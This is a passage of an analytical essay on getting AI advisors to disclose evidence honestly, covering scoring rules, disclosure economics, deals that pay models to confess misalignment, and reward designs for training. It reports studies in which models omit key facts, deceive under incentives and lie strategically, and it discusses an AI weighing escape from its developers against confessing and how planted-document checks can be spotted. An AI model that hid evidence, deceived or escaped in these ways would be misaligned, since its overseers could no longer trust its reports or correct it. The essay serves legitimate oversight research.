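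Planted documents can deter withholding as well as measure it. Suppose one in ten of the unfavourable documents an advisor sees is planted, and the advisor can't tell which. Each time it hides a document, it then has a 10% chance of being caught, the same rate as in the penalty calculation, even if the engineer finds none of the real documents it hid. However, she must keep the fake failed inspections out of the files that people use to build the bridge.

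This deterrent disappears if the advisor recognises the planted documents, because it can disclose those and hide the real ones. The engineer could make them harder to spot by using genuine records from earlier projects with the names and dates changed. She would still be testing only for the kinds of evidence she had thought to plant.

### How often models leave things out

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks, lists omission among the main gaps in existing tests. Some studies have begun to test for it, but they measure different things, so their results can't be combined into a single rate.

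Models omit important facts even when they have nothing to gain. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service agents that could see company rules and order records hidden from the customer. In one case, a customer wanted to remove a garden hose from a larger order. One agent explained that it could cancel only the whole order, so the customer decided not to cancel. Another agent, which had to write private notes before each step, never mentioned the rule, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

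Across five models and three kinds of service, more private reasoning did not reliably lead to more disclosure. GPT-4.1 completed the same retail task twice in a row 63.5% of the time without the notes and 52.5% with them. In failed conversations, agents most often left out limits on what the customer could do and corrections of the customer's mistakes. Supplying the missing facts made an agent's next action more likely to be right, and instructing agents to disclose them improved results overall. Such an instruction is probably worth trying before anything more elaborate.

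Incentives can make AI models more deceptive. *DecepEval* (2026) presents 1,532 professional tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that adds an inducement, such as pressure or a reward. The inducements increased deception across nine models, including those that were rarely deceptive without them. Evidence on whether AI research agents report selectively is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that they do, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results instead.

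*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) is the most direct test of strategic omission. One model, the sender, had 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Its payoff was higher if a second model, the receiver, judged some of those facts favourably. The receiver could check some claims, and each fact the sender stated slightly reduced the sender's payoff. The omission score is the share of facts the sender left out, weighted by how much each mattered to its payoff.

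| Sender | Omission with 12 facts | Omission with 24 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.77 |

Some of this silence just avoided the cost of stating facts. But Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much the receiver could check, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. Grok invented and exaggerated facts much more when the receiver could check nothing. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead.

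## Advisors that care what the overseer decides

The schemes so far assume that an advisor wants only its payment, but it may also want the engineer to make a particular decision. Suppose the contractor supplies the AI advisor, and the engineer will approve a 1 June opening if she puts the chance of meeting that date at 0.7 or more. Approval is worth G to the contractor. An AI system could also have a stake in the decision that nobody intended, for example if its training rewarded it whenever users accepted its plans.

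The advisor believes the chance is 0.6, and the engineer pays it by the Brier score with a scale of b, meaning that she multiplies every penalty by b. Reporting 0.7 raises the expected penalty by (0.7 − 0.6)² × b, or 0.01b, but it also wins approval. The advisor is therefore honest only if b is above 100G. If approval is worth $1,000, the scale has to be more than $100,000, and beliefs closer to the threshold require even more:

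| Advisor's belief | Expected cost of reporting 0.7 | Scale needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04b | 25G |
| 0.60 | 0.01b | 100G |
| 0.65 | 0.0025b | 400G |
| 0.69 | 0.0001b | 10,000G |

However large b is, an advisor whose belief is close enough to 0.7 will lie. If b is 100G, the engineer could approve only reports of 0.8 or more. Advisors with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.8 would then claim 0.8, while those below 0.7 would lose more by lying than they would gain from approval. She would make the right decision, but only if she knew G, and she could no longer tell a belief of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

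The stake also affects which evidence the advisor shows. In the deliberation mechanism, suppose the steel date alone moves the planner to 0.7, and the failed weld would bring him down to 0.6. Hiding the weld lowers the advisor's score by 0.023 nats, so the multiplier on its payment must exceed about 44G to outweigh the gain from approval, G.

### Cancelling the stake

The engineer can subtract the advisor's stake in the decision from its reward, instead of making the reward large enough to outweigh the stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, depending on the chance of rain. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision.

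In the bridge example, the engineer deducts G from the advisor's payment whenever she approves the date. The advisor then gains nothing overall from approval, so even a small Brier payment makes honesty its best choice. Boutilier proved that every payment that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form. The engineer doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as she promises to make the right deduction for whatever she decides. Without a deduction, keeping the threshold secret makes lying less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

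An advisor that can refuse to report creates another difficulty. If the engineer would approve the date without advice, the advisor can stay silent and keep G. To persuade it to report, she has to add a fixed payment that covers G and the advisor's expected penalty. In effect, she pays the advisor about G whenever she rejects the date. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who mostly share the decision maker's interests, have only a small stake, or have to give a forecast. An overseer who controls an AI advisor can at least require it to report.

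She also has to know how large the stake is. Suppose G is between 4 and 5, and b is 50. Without a deduction, an advisor with a stake of 5 would report 0.7 for any belief between about 0.38 and 0.7. If she deducts 4.5, the remaining stake is at most 0.5, and the advisor would lie only if its belief were between 0.6 and 0.7. If G is really 4, she has deducted too much, and an advisor with a belief between 0.7 and 0.8 would understate it to avoid approval. Boutilier derives general limits on such errors and points out that they do little damage, because the decision maker is almost indifferent between her options near the threshold.

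The same deduction should work for evidence, since it depends on her decision and not on what persuaded her. An advisor that gains nothing from approval has no outside reason to hide the weld. However, the stake is hard to estimate. She can probably work out what approval is worth to a contractor, but an AI system's stake might come from its training, and its developers may not know what it wants or how strongly.

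### Paying for a recommendation

A badly chosen payment rule can give a neutral advisor a stake in the decision. Suppose an advisor recommends one of two repair methods and forecasts the probability that the work will finish on time. The engineer follows the recommendation and pays the advisor according to the forecast's Brier score. The first method has a 0.7 chance of finishing on time, and the second is certain to be late. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21 for the first method and zero for the second, so the advisor does best by recommending the second.

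The engineer can't fix this by scoring forecasts for both methods, because she sees the result of only one. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that any payment that avoids the problem must give or sell the advisor shares in the project, with each share paying in proportion to what the decision maker gets from the project.

The simplest version gives the advisor a fixed share of the project's value. In another version, the advisor also reports how valuable it expects the project to be. An advisor that reports r receives r shares for a total price of r²/2, with the price per share rising steadily from 0 to r. Suppose finishing on time is worth 1 and finishing late is worth nothing. If the advisor recommends the first method and believes it has a 70% chance of finishing on time, an honest report of 0.7 gets it 0.7 shares with an expected value of 0.7 each. It pays 0.245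 for them, so its expected profit is 0.49 − 0.245 = 0.245. Reporting 0.9 instead would lower that profit to 0.225, and recommending the second method with an honest report would earn nothing.

The only forecast about the outcome that such a rule can strictly reward is an accurate estimate of the recommended action's expected value. Also rewarding accurate forecasts of how much the results might vary, or of the chance of a particular outcome, would again favour actions with predictable results. The engineer therefore gets a good recommendation but not the evidence behind it.

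Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several advisors, none should be able to profit if the project goes badly. In an ordinary prediction market, an advisor can make money by betting on a delay. If the engineer also follows its recommendations, the advisor then has a reason to recommend a method that causes the delay.

Giving an advisor a share of the engineer's gains and losses can also limit the damage from an outside stake. Suppose the engineer gains 3 from approving the date if the bridge opens on time and loses 7 if it is late, so she breaks even when the probability of opening on time is 0.7. An advisor who has a tenth of her gains and losses, and an outside gain of 0.05 if she approves, will mislead her only if her expected loss from approving is below 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. The advisor is therefore honest at a probability of 0.6, where her expected loss is 1, but lies at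 0.69, where it is only 0.1.

### Why silence can be bad news

Economists who study disclosure have found that an advisor's stake in the decision can lead it to reveal evidence without payment, if the overseer can check that evidence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can withhold the number but can't lie about it. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

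The same reasoning applies to the bridge. Suppose the advisor's evidence justifies some probability that the bridge will open on time, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The advisor wants the engineer's estimate to be as high as possible. If every advisor stayed silent, she would estimate 0.5, so advisors whose evidence justifies more than 0.5 would rather show it. Silence would then imply a value below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so advisors whose evidence justifies more than 0.25 would show it too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until silence implies the worst possible evidence.

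Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that a salesman with many pieces of data reveals everything relevant to the purchase if the buyer's beliefs are right on average. The salesman withholds something only if the buyer's opinion is then at least as good as it would be with full disclosure. If silence made the buyer's opinion too favourable in some cases, it would have to make it too unfavourable in others, and in those other cases the salesman would have spoken.

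This result depends on strong assumptions. In Grossman's example, the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that in his model the buyer can even check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." The overseer also has to know which way the advisor leans. If the advisor might want either approval or rejection, she can't tell what kind of evidence it is withholding when it stays silent.

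Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. Suppose the files contain 20 weld inspections and the engineer has time to read five. In equilibrium, the advisor shows her the five best, and she assumes that the other 15 are no better than the worst of the five. Her estimate is right on average, but she never learns which weld failed.

Even a small cost of disclosure also stops the unravelling early. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents a version of Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model in which a firm discloses only if this raises its price by more than the cost. If the evidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the firm withholds everything below twice the cost. Similarly, if showing a document is as bad for the advisor as lowering the engineer's estimate by 0.1, the engineer sees no evidence below 0.2.

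### When the advisor may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers hold back forecasts whose release would affect only the share price. In the model, as Smith presents it, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove that. Investors then can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no information, so managers can conceal bad news by staying silent.

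Suppose there is a 25% chance that the advisor found no evidence about the opening date, in which case the right estimate is 0.5. Otherwise, the value of its evidence is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, the advisor withholds any evidence below 1/3. Out of 100 such advisors, on average 25 have no evidence, 25 have evidence below 1/3 and 50 have evidence above 1/3. The first two groups stay silent, and their average values are 1/2 and 1/6, so the engineer should estimate 1/3 when an advisor is silent. An advisor with evidence worth exactly 1/3 is therefore indifferent between showing it and staying silent.

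| Chance that the advisor has no evidence | Evidence withheld | Share of silent advisors that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 0.09 | 90% |
| 4% | Below 0.17 | 80% |
| 25% | Below 0.33 | 50% |
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |

Even a 1% chance that the advisor has nothing to report lets it hide the worst evidence, which is what the engineer most needs to see.

A record of what the advisor has seen can restore the pressure to disclose. If a log shows that the advisor opened the inspection folder, the chance that it found nothing might fall from 25% to 1%, and the threshold below which it can hide evidence then falls from 0.33 to 0.09. The record doesn't have to contain the evidence. If it shows that the advisor opened twelve inspection reports and its own report cites eleven, the engineer can assume that the twelfth was bad. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*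 finds the same pattern in a model where a firm withholds less the more likely investors are to learn whether it has received information.

This makes the logs and audits from the previous section more useful than you would expect from their detection rates. An engineer who can prove that the advisor had evidence doesn't have to find out what the evidence was or calculate a penalty. She only has to assume the worst and act on that assumption, though an honest advisor that forgets to mention a document suffers the same consequence.

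### Announcing a policy, or adding a rival

*Evidence games* (2017), by Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry, shows that, under natural conditions, an overseer who commits to a policy in advance gets the same result as one who simply responds to the evidence she sees. Under these conditions, the engineer would do no better by trying to force out the remaining evidence with an announcement that she will treat all silence as the worst case. The conditions concern how the evidence is structured, and also require that an advisor slightly prefer to tell the whole truth when it has nothing to gain by hiding it.

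The example with a 25% chance of no evidence shows why a harsher policy doesn't help. The engineer wants her estimate to match what the advisor's evidence justifies, or to be 0.5 if the advisor has none. The table gives her average squared error under four policies.

| Estimate she announces for silence | Evidence withheld | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.2 | 0.025 |
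| 1/3 | Below 1/3 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.031 |

Treating silence as 0 gets the advisor to reveal all its evidence, but it gives the overseer a very wrong estimate whenever the advisor has none. Her best policy is to treat silence as 1/3, which she would have chosen without a commitment. If she wants the documents for other decisions, as with the failed weld, she may still prefer to treat silence as 0 and accept the worse estimate.

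When showing evidence lowers an advisor's payoff, the overseer can improve her estimate by committing to how she will treat silence. Suppose that every advisor has evidence and showing it lowers their payoff by 0.1. Without a commitment, advisors withhold everything below 0.2. If she promises to treat silence as 0, they withhold only what is below 0.1. The deliberation mechanism relies on a similar promise to ignore numbers given without a rationale, because writing one takes effort.

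The engineer can also listen to a party with the opposite interest. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between interested parties can replace scepticism on the decision-maker's part. Suppose a residents' group wants to delay the opening, and its advisor has read the same files. If the contractor's advisor shows only good news, the residents' advisor can show the failed weld. Even an engineer who believes whatever she sees then reaches the right decision, as long as someone with the missing evidence prefers it to the wrong decision she would otherwise make. Adding a second contractor who also wants approval would not help. Debate relies on the same kind of rivalry.

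More advisors do not always help the overseer. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), when hiding or falsifying information is costly, greater openness by one advisor can encourage the others to reveal more. But when disclosure is costly, each advisor may reveal less because it expects the others to speak, and the overseer can end up worse off than with fewer advisors.

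### Claims the engineer cannot check

Scepticism works because the advisor can prove good news when it has some. But it can't prove that the site manager sounded confident on an unrecorded call. If the advisor always wants a higher estimate, it will say the manager sounded confident regardless, so the engineer should ignore that claim.

An advisor whose interests are closer to the overseer's can tell her something, but only in broad terms. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in 1982. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the advisor wants her estimate to be 0.1 above it. No equilibrium has more than two distinct messages, which mean "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If the advisor tried to give exact figures, she would expect each to be 0.1 too high and correct for it, and the advisor would then exaggerate more. With a bias of 0.01 instead of 0.1,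 up to seven messages are possible. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the advisor can't credibly tell her anything.

When evidence is too hard to check, Grossman suggests a warranty as a substitute. A car buyer can't easily verify how well the manufacturer built a car, but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers draw the same conclusion as they do from silence. The contractor could agree to pay the engineer if the bridge opens late, which would reassure her about the date, although she still wouldn't learn what the site manager said.

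### Options the engineer has not thought of

Several of the earlier schemes reward advisors only for evidence on questions the engineer has thought to ask. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) studies experts who know about possibilities the decision maker has never considered and who may be worse off if they mention them.

In Piermont's example, an investor chooses between assets A, B and C with advice from a broker. The best choice depends on whether the exchange rate is favourable, which has a 50% chance, but the investor hasn't thought of exchange rates. The broker earns nothing from A, 2 from B and 4 from C. The expected payoffs of three possible plans are:

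| Plan | Investor | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| B in every case | 3 | 2 |
| A if the exchange rate is favourable, otherwise B | 5 | 1 |
| C if the exchange rate is favourable, otherwise B | 4 | 3 |

If the broker says nothing, the investor chooses B. If the broker mentions exchange rates, the investor switches to the second plan and the broker loses 1, so the broker stays silent. The third plan would be better for both of them than B alone. (Piermont's text names a different plan at this point, but by the payoffs in the example that plan would leave the investor worse off.)

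Piermont's solution gives the broker a veto:

1. The investor proposes the best plan given what they currently know.
2. The broker can reveal something new.
3. The investor proposes a new plan, which replaces the old one only if the broker agrees.
4. The process repeats until the broker rejects a proposal or has nothing to add.

The broker can now mention exchange rates safely, because the investor can't impose the second plan. Of the plans the broker would accept, the third is best for the investor, and they each gain 1 from it.

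The process may need several rounds because experts do better by revealing things gradually. Suppose the investor doesn't know about asset B either and starts with A, which gives the investor 2 and the broker nothing. If the broker revealed everything at once, the investor would propose the second plan and the broker would get 1. If the broker reveals only asset B first, the broker secures 2, then mentions exchange rates and ends up with 3. The investor gets 4 instead of 5, in exchange for learning about options that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

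Piermont proved that any scheme that gets the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to one of this kind. An investor who wants the best guarantee without guessing what the expert might know should propose the best acceptable plan in each round. But if the decision maker can't make a binding promise to respect the veto, no scheme guarantees full revelation. Piermont doubts, for example, that a politician drafting a law could credibly promise a scientific adviser a veto over later drafts. An engineer could put such a promise in a contract with a consultant. She would have more reason to hesitate before promising an AI advisor a veto, since it would stop her from using what she had learned whenever the advisor preferred the old plan.

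### Paying an AI system to reveal facts about itself

An AI system may have evidence about its own aims that its developers lack. It might be working towards something they didn't intend, which researchers call misalignment, and revealing this could lead them to retrain it. Some researchers propose paying such systems to disclose their misalignment.

Suppose an AI system values a successful escape from its developers' control at 1,000, has a 1% chance of succeeding and gets nothing if it fails. Trying to escape has an expected value of 10. If the developers offer a reward worth 15 for confessing, confessing is better only if the system thinks its chance of getting the reward is above 10/15, or 67%. The developers would probably be glad to give this reward, so both sides could gain if the system believed they would.

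In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 language models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment, with larger shares for more important and convincing evidence. They ran each model five times, and only two models reported anything. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported once that users could prompt it to produce biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported several faults, such as making things up, and suggested that its wish for the reward was itself a subtle form of scheming.

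Finlinson and West judged these faults real but minor and paid for all six reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for donations to alignment research, and Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for its share to be spent on testing it for bias. Finlinson and West ran a standard test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 68, a moderate lean towards stereotypes on a scale where 50 means no bias. *Xodarap's Shortform* reports that in the July round, Gemini 2.0 Flash no longer claimed to be misaligned, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

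The experiment shows that developers can make and keep such offers, but it provides little evidence that the offers lead models to reveal serious secrets. The two models described faults that researchers already knew about. The other models may have had nothing to confess, may not have believed the offer, or may have expected to gain more by waiting. A model about to be deleted would have less reason to wait, so a denial from it would be more informative.

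Rewarding convincing confessions also encourages false ones. Claude Sonnet 4 said that the offer gave it a reason to make up misalignment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro warned that a flood of crafted reports could distract researchers from real problems. It would be safer to reward only confessions that developers can confirm, for example by running a prompt that the model says will make it misbehave. Finlinson and West asked for such a prompt where possible but did not require one.

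The reward doesn't have to be money. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some of an AI's unintended aims, such as wanting a high score from a grader, may take few resources to satisfy. If developers satisfied such an aim, the AI would have less reason to hide the aim and more reason to trust later offers.

### Why an AI system might doubt the promise

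Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) explains why an AI system might reasonably reject a genuine offer. Developers often test models in invented situations and largely control what a model learns about the world. No law protects an AI system from fraud. A model can't easily tell whether an offer is real or a test, or even whether the person making it works for the model's developer.

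Forethought drafted a policy that an AI company could adopt to make its promises more believable. The company would reserve a pair of markers, called honesty tags, for statements that a model can trust. It would train models to recognise the tags, stop users from typing them, log every use and publish a compliance report each quarter. It would also make sure models understood the policy, and would not make false offers of cooperation to versions that didn't. The company would keep the weights of every model it deploys so that it could later compensate models for harm they suffered by helping.

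The policy has exceptions. False statements between the tags may appear in a model's pretraining data, because real discussions of the policy could include them. A company may also use such statements to test models that it has trained not to rely on the tags. Forethought calls the draft a rough research note and leaves open how firmly a company should commit to each part.

Researchers learn a lot by deceiving models, so honesty limits what they can learn. Planted documents, for example, work only if the advisor can't tell which are fake. Under the draft policy, an overseer could still plant a false inspection record outside the tags. But she couldn't put a false offer inside the tags to see how an ordinary model would respond to a real one. Finlinson and West took a similar approach on a small scale. They told the models when a run was only a test of the prompt, and they published a record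 of the payments.

Deals could work with AI systems that already have unintended aims, even if nobody else knows what those aims are. A system that knows its own aims can weigh the offer against them, whereas Boutilier's deduction requires the overseer to know the advisor's stake in the decision. But the reward has to be worth more to the system than keeping its secret, which may be impossible if the system is capable and has a good chance of escape.

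### Building a predictor with no stake

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building AI advisors that have no stake in the overseer's decision. They trace this stake to two features of current training. Models first learn to imitate text by people, who have goals of their own, and then receive rewards for answers that please evaluators. Both can produce a system that tries to influence people rather than inform them.

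Their alternative, called Scientist AI, has four main steps:

1. Software rewrites each source as a statement about the world. Measurements, completed calculations and proofs count as facts. Most other text becomes a record that somebody said something.
2. A predictor learns to estimate whether the things people said are true, treating each claim as one possible explanation of why they said it.
3. Training compares the predictor only with a fixed set of data and prior assumptions. It never rewards the predictor for what happens after somebody uses an answer.
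4. Separate code decides whether to release an answer and withholds it if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

If the contractor emailed that the steel would arrive on 10 May, the data would record that the contractor wrote this. The predictor would estimate whether the steel will arrive. It could predict how the engineer would react to its answer, but its training would never have rewarded it for getting a particular reaction.

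That restriction also rules out using most rewards for disclosure in training. The deliberation mechanism, for example, rewards an advisor for changing someone's forecast, which is a consequence of its report. The restriction would allow a plain accuracy score on a fixed set of past questions.

The predictor could still show some of its evidence. A component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to a question, such as "a weld failed inspection", and the predictor estimates the probability that each is true. The system can return these statements with its answer. Training penalises a list of statements whose probabilities don't fit the conclusion, so a false rationale should be harder to maintain than if it were written separately after the answer. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor might contain information that can't be expressed in words, and a consistent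 list of statements could still leave out the failed weld inspection.

The main safety result puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how well they meet the training objective. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. For example, if the largest share is one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the chance is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small but don't measure them for a real system.

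The result also applies only to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. Leaving out one failed weld may not fall into either category. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or a biased choice of training data. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software for rewriting sources has to do, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. They also assume that, in subjects with few directly confirmed facts, the predictor will learn to separate what is true from what people say, and they treat this assumption as something to test.

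Bengio and colleagues warn that the risks from unintended goals grow as AI systems become more capable. This is also a reason not to rely on deals alone, since a deal has to offer the advisor more than it would gain by pursuing those goals. If a disinterested predictor works as intended, the engineer would not have to estimate the advisor's stake or persuade it to trust her. Supporters of deals can reply that companies already use systems trained in other ways, and that a predictor nobody has built can't reveal what those systems are hiding. Developers could combine the two approaches by using a disinterested predictor to check other systems' confessions.

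Even if the predictor has no stake in what the engineer decides, the contractor still does. If the contractor runs the predictor, it can choose which questions to ask and which answers to pass on, so it can keep the failed weld out of the report even if the predictor would have identified it. To prevent this, the engineer would have to run the predictor herself on a complete copy of the files.

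## Training language models with these rewards

Most developers already use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. Many of the payments described so far could serve as that reward, but Bengio and colleagues would exclude any reward for influencing a reader from training.

### From a payment to a reward

Suppose a developer has the files of a finished bridge project and knows that the bridge opened late. Training on that project has four steps:

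1. The model reads the files and writes several reports.
2. Software calculates the payment for each report.
3. The software subtracts the group's average payment from each one.
4. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make reports with above-average payments more likely and the others less likely.

The table follows three reports through these steps. The last two columns add 0.1 for mentioning the failed weld.

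| Report | Brier score alone | Relative to average | Brier score plus disclosure | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, mentions the weld | −0.49 | +0.11 | −0.39 | +0.17 |
| 0.7, omits the weld | −0.49 | +0.11 | −0.49 | +0.07 |
| 0.9, omits the weld | −0.81 | −0.21 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

If the reward is the Brier score alone, training reinforces the first two reports equally. Rewarding disclosure as well favours the first, but training still reinforces the second because its reward is above the group's average.

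Only differences within the group matter, so adding a constant to every payment changes nothing. Many of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which usually also divides by the spread of the payments, so multiplying every payment by ten has no effect either. The deliberation mechanism uses a large multiplier to make writing a rationale worth the effort. With GRPO's scaling, the developer would instead have to make the disclosure payment large compared with other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for long reports.

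A theorem about a payment rule identifies the report that a rational advisor would choose, but training can only compare reports that the model writes. If the model mentions the weld in one report out of 1,000, a group of 64 reports has only a 6% chance of including a mention, and the model learns nothing about disclosure from the other groups. Many of the theorems also assume that the other advisors' behaviour stays fixed, but copies of one model all change together during training.

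### Knowledge without a source

A model may also be unable to identify its evidence. It can cite page 4,112 for the failed weld, but much of its knowledge comes from training text and is stored in its weights. Suppose it lowers its forecast from 0.7 to 0.6 because it was trained on thousands of accounts of similar projects that ran late. It has no page to cite and may not even be able to determine why its forecast fell.

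If the developer rewards only forecasts that cite a source, the model can earn the reward by ignoring knowledge it can't attribute to a source or by inventing one. It would be better to let the model label such knowledge as a general impression, reward it through the accuracy of the forecast, and reserve the disclosure reward for documents in the files. The model might then label its evidence about the weld as a general impression too. The developer could catch this by removing page 4,112 and checking whether the forecast changes.

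### Paying for honest confidence

Developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence q in each answer and used the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is a Brier penalty. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, giving it with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16 on average.

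Damani and colleagues proved that, with the Brier penalty, a model earns the most on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. This does not hold if a logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with that confidence, would then earn −0.27 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0.

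The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
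|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly and almost eliminated the calibration error on the task used for training. On other tests, the error was still substantial, but less than half of what it was after training on correctness alone.

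This reward depends on the model's conclusion and its stated confidence that the conclusion is right. The model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty, but the reward formula doesn't include it. When an important paragraph is missing, a confidence of 0.2 gets the same reward with or without a note about what is missing. Training may still encourage such notes if writing them helps the model choose a better number, but the reward doesn't measure whether they are true or complete.

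### Rewards based on other answers

Both experiments with peer prediction rewards used questions with known answers, but the researchers computed the rewards without those answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* scores answers much as Lu, Xu and colleagues scored written reviews. A participant's reward increases with how much its answer helps a small language model, called the expert, predict another participant's answer.

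The researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. The method worked better than asking a judge model with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly.

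A separate test measured how well each kind of score distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times as large as the expert.

These results are encouraging for an overseer who is weaker than her advisor. However, three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, so an honest answer was usually scored on how well it predicted other honest answers. If most of the copies had told the same lie, the lie might have scored well. The researchers leave collusion as an open problem. The reward covers the whole text of an answer, including any reasoning in it, but every copy saw the same question and none had private evidence to disclose.

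*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The researchers had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion attached, then checked the questions themselves. The model they trained, SmolLM3-3B, answered each training question 64 times and each time predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". These 64 responses served as the crowd, so the reward could be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

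Before training, adding the user's opinion changed SmolLM3's answer to 23% of the test questions. After training, it changed only 4%, and accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by two points. Three of four other small models showed no significant improvement on the same questions. A simpler method that trained SmolLM3 on correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum is useful mainly when correct answers are hard to get.

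The researchers also tried three related payment rules with different theoretical guarantees. The table shows the change in percentage points under the model's ordinary instructions:

| Reward | Guarantee for honest answers | Change in sycophancy | Change in accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | An equilibrium in large groups | −19 | +13 |
| Robust truth serum | A strict equilibrium in any group of three or more | +11 | −13 |
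| Robust truth serum with a fixed budget | As above, and no other equilibrium pays the group more | 0 | −5 |
| Peer truth serum | An equilibrium only under further conditions on beliefs | −15 | +14 |

The rules with the strongest guarantees for small groups failed, and the rule with the weakest guarantee did almost as well as the original. The researchers suspect that the two successful rules worked in training because they give larger rewards for rarer answers. They call this a conjecture, since they compared only four rules on one set of questions.

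Their theory also failed to predict other results. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy by 14 points, although that part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer. When they rewarded only the answers, the model came to give the same answer to almost everything. Once the predictions match that answer too, every response earns zero, so training doesn't push the model away from it. The researchers proved that honest answers earn more than sycophantic ones in large groups, but they note that this doesn't prove training will make the model more honest.

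The truth serum rewarded a conclusion and a belief about how others would answer. All 64 responses came from the same weights and the same question, so they differed only through random sampling. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an advisor that has read a document nobody else has seen.

### Beliefs that a simulator can check

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in simulated worlds, where software can calculate exactly what an agent's observations support. In one task, an object is under one of four cups. After lifting cups 1 and 3, the agent knows the object is under cup 2 or cup 4. A reward for the right answer would reinforce guessing half the time. The paper's reward is about zero for lifting another cup and −7.42 for guessing, even if the guess is right.

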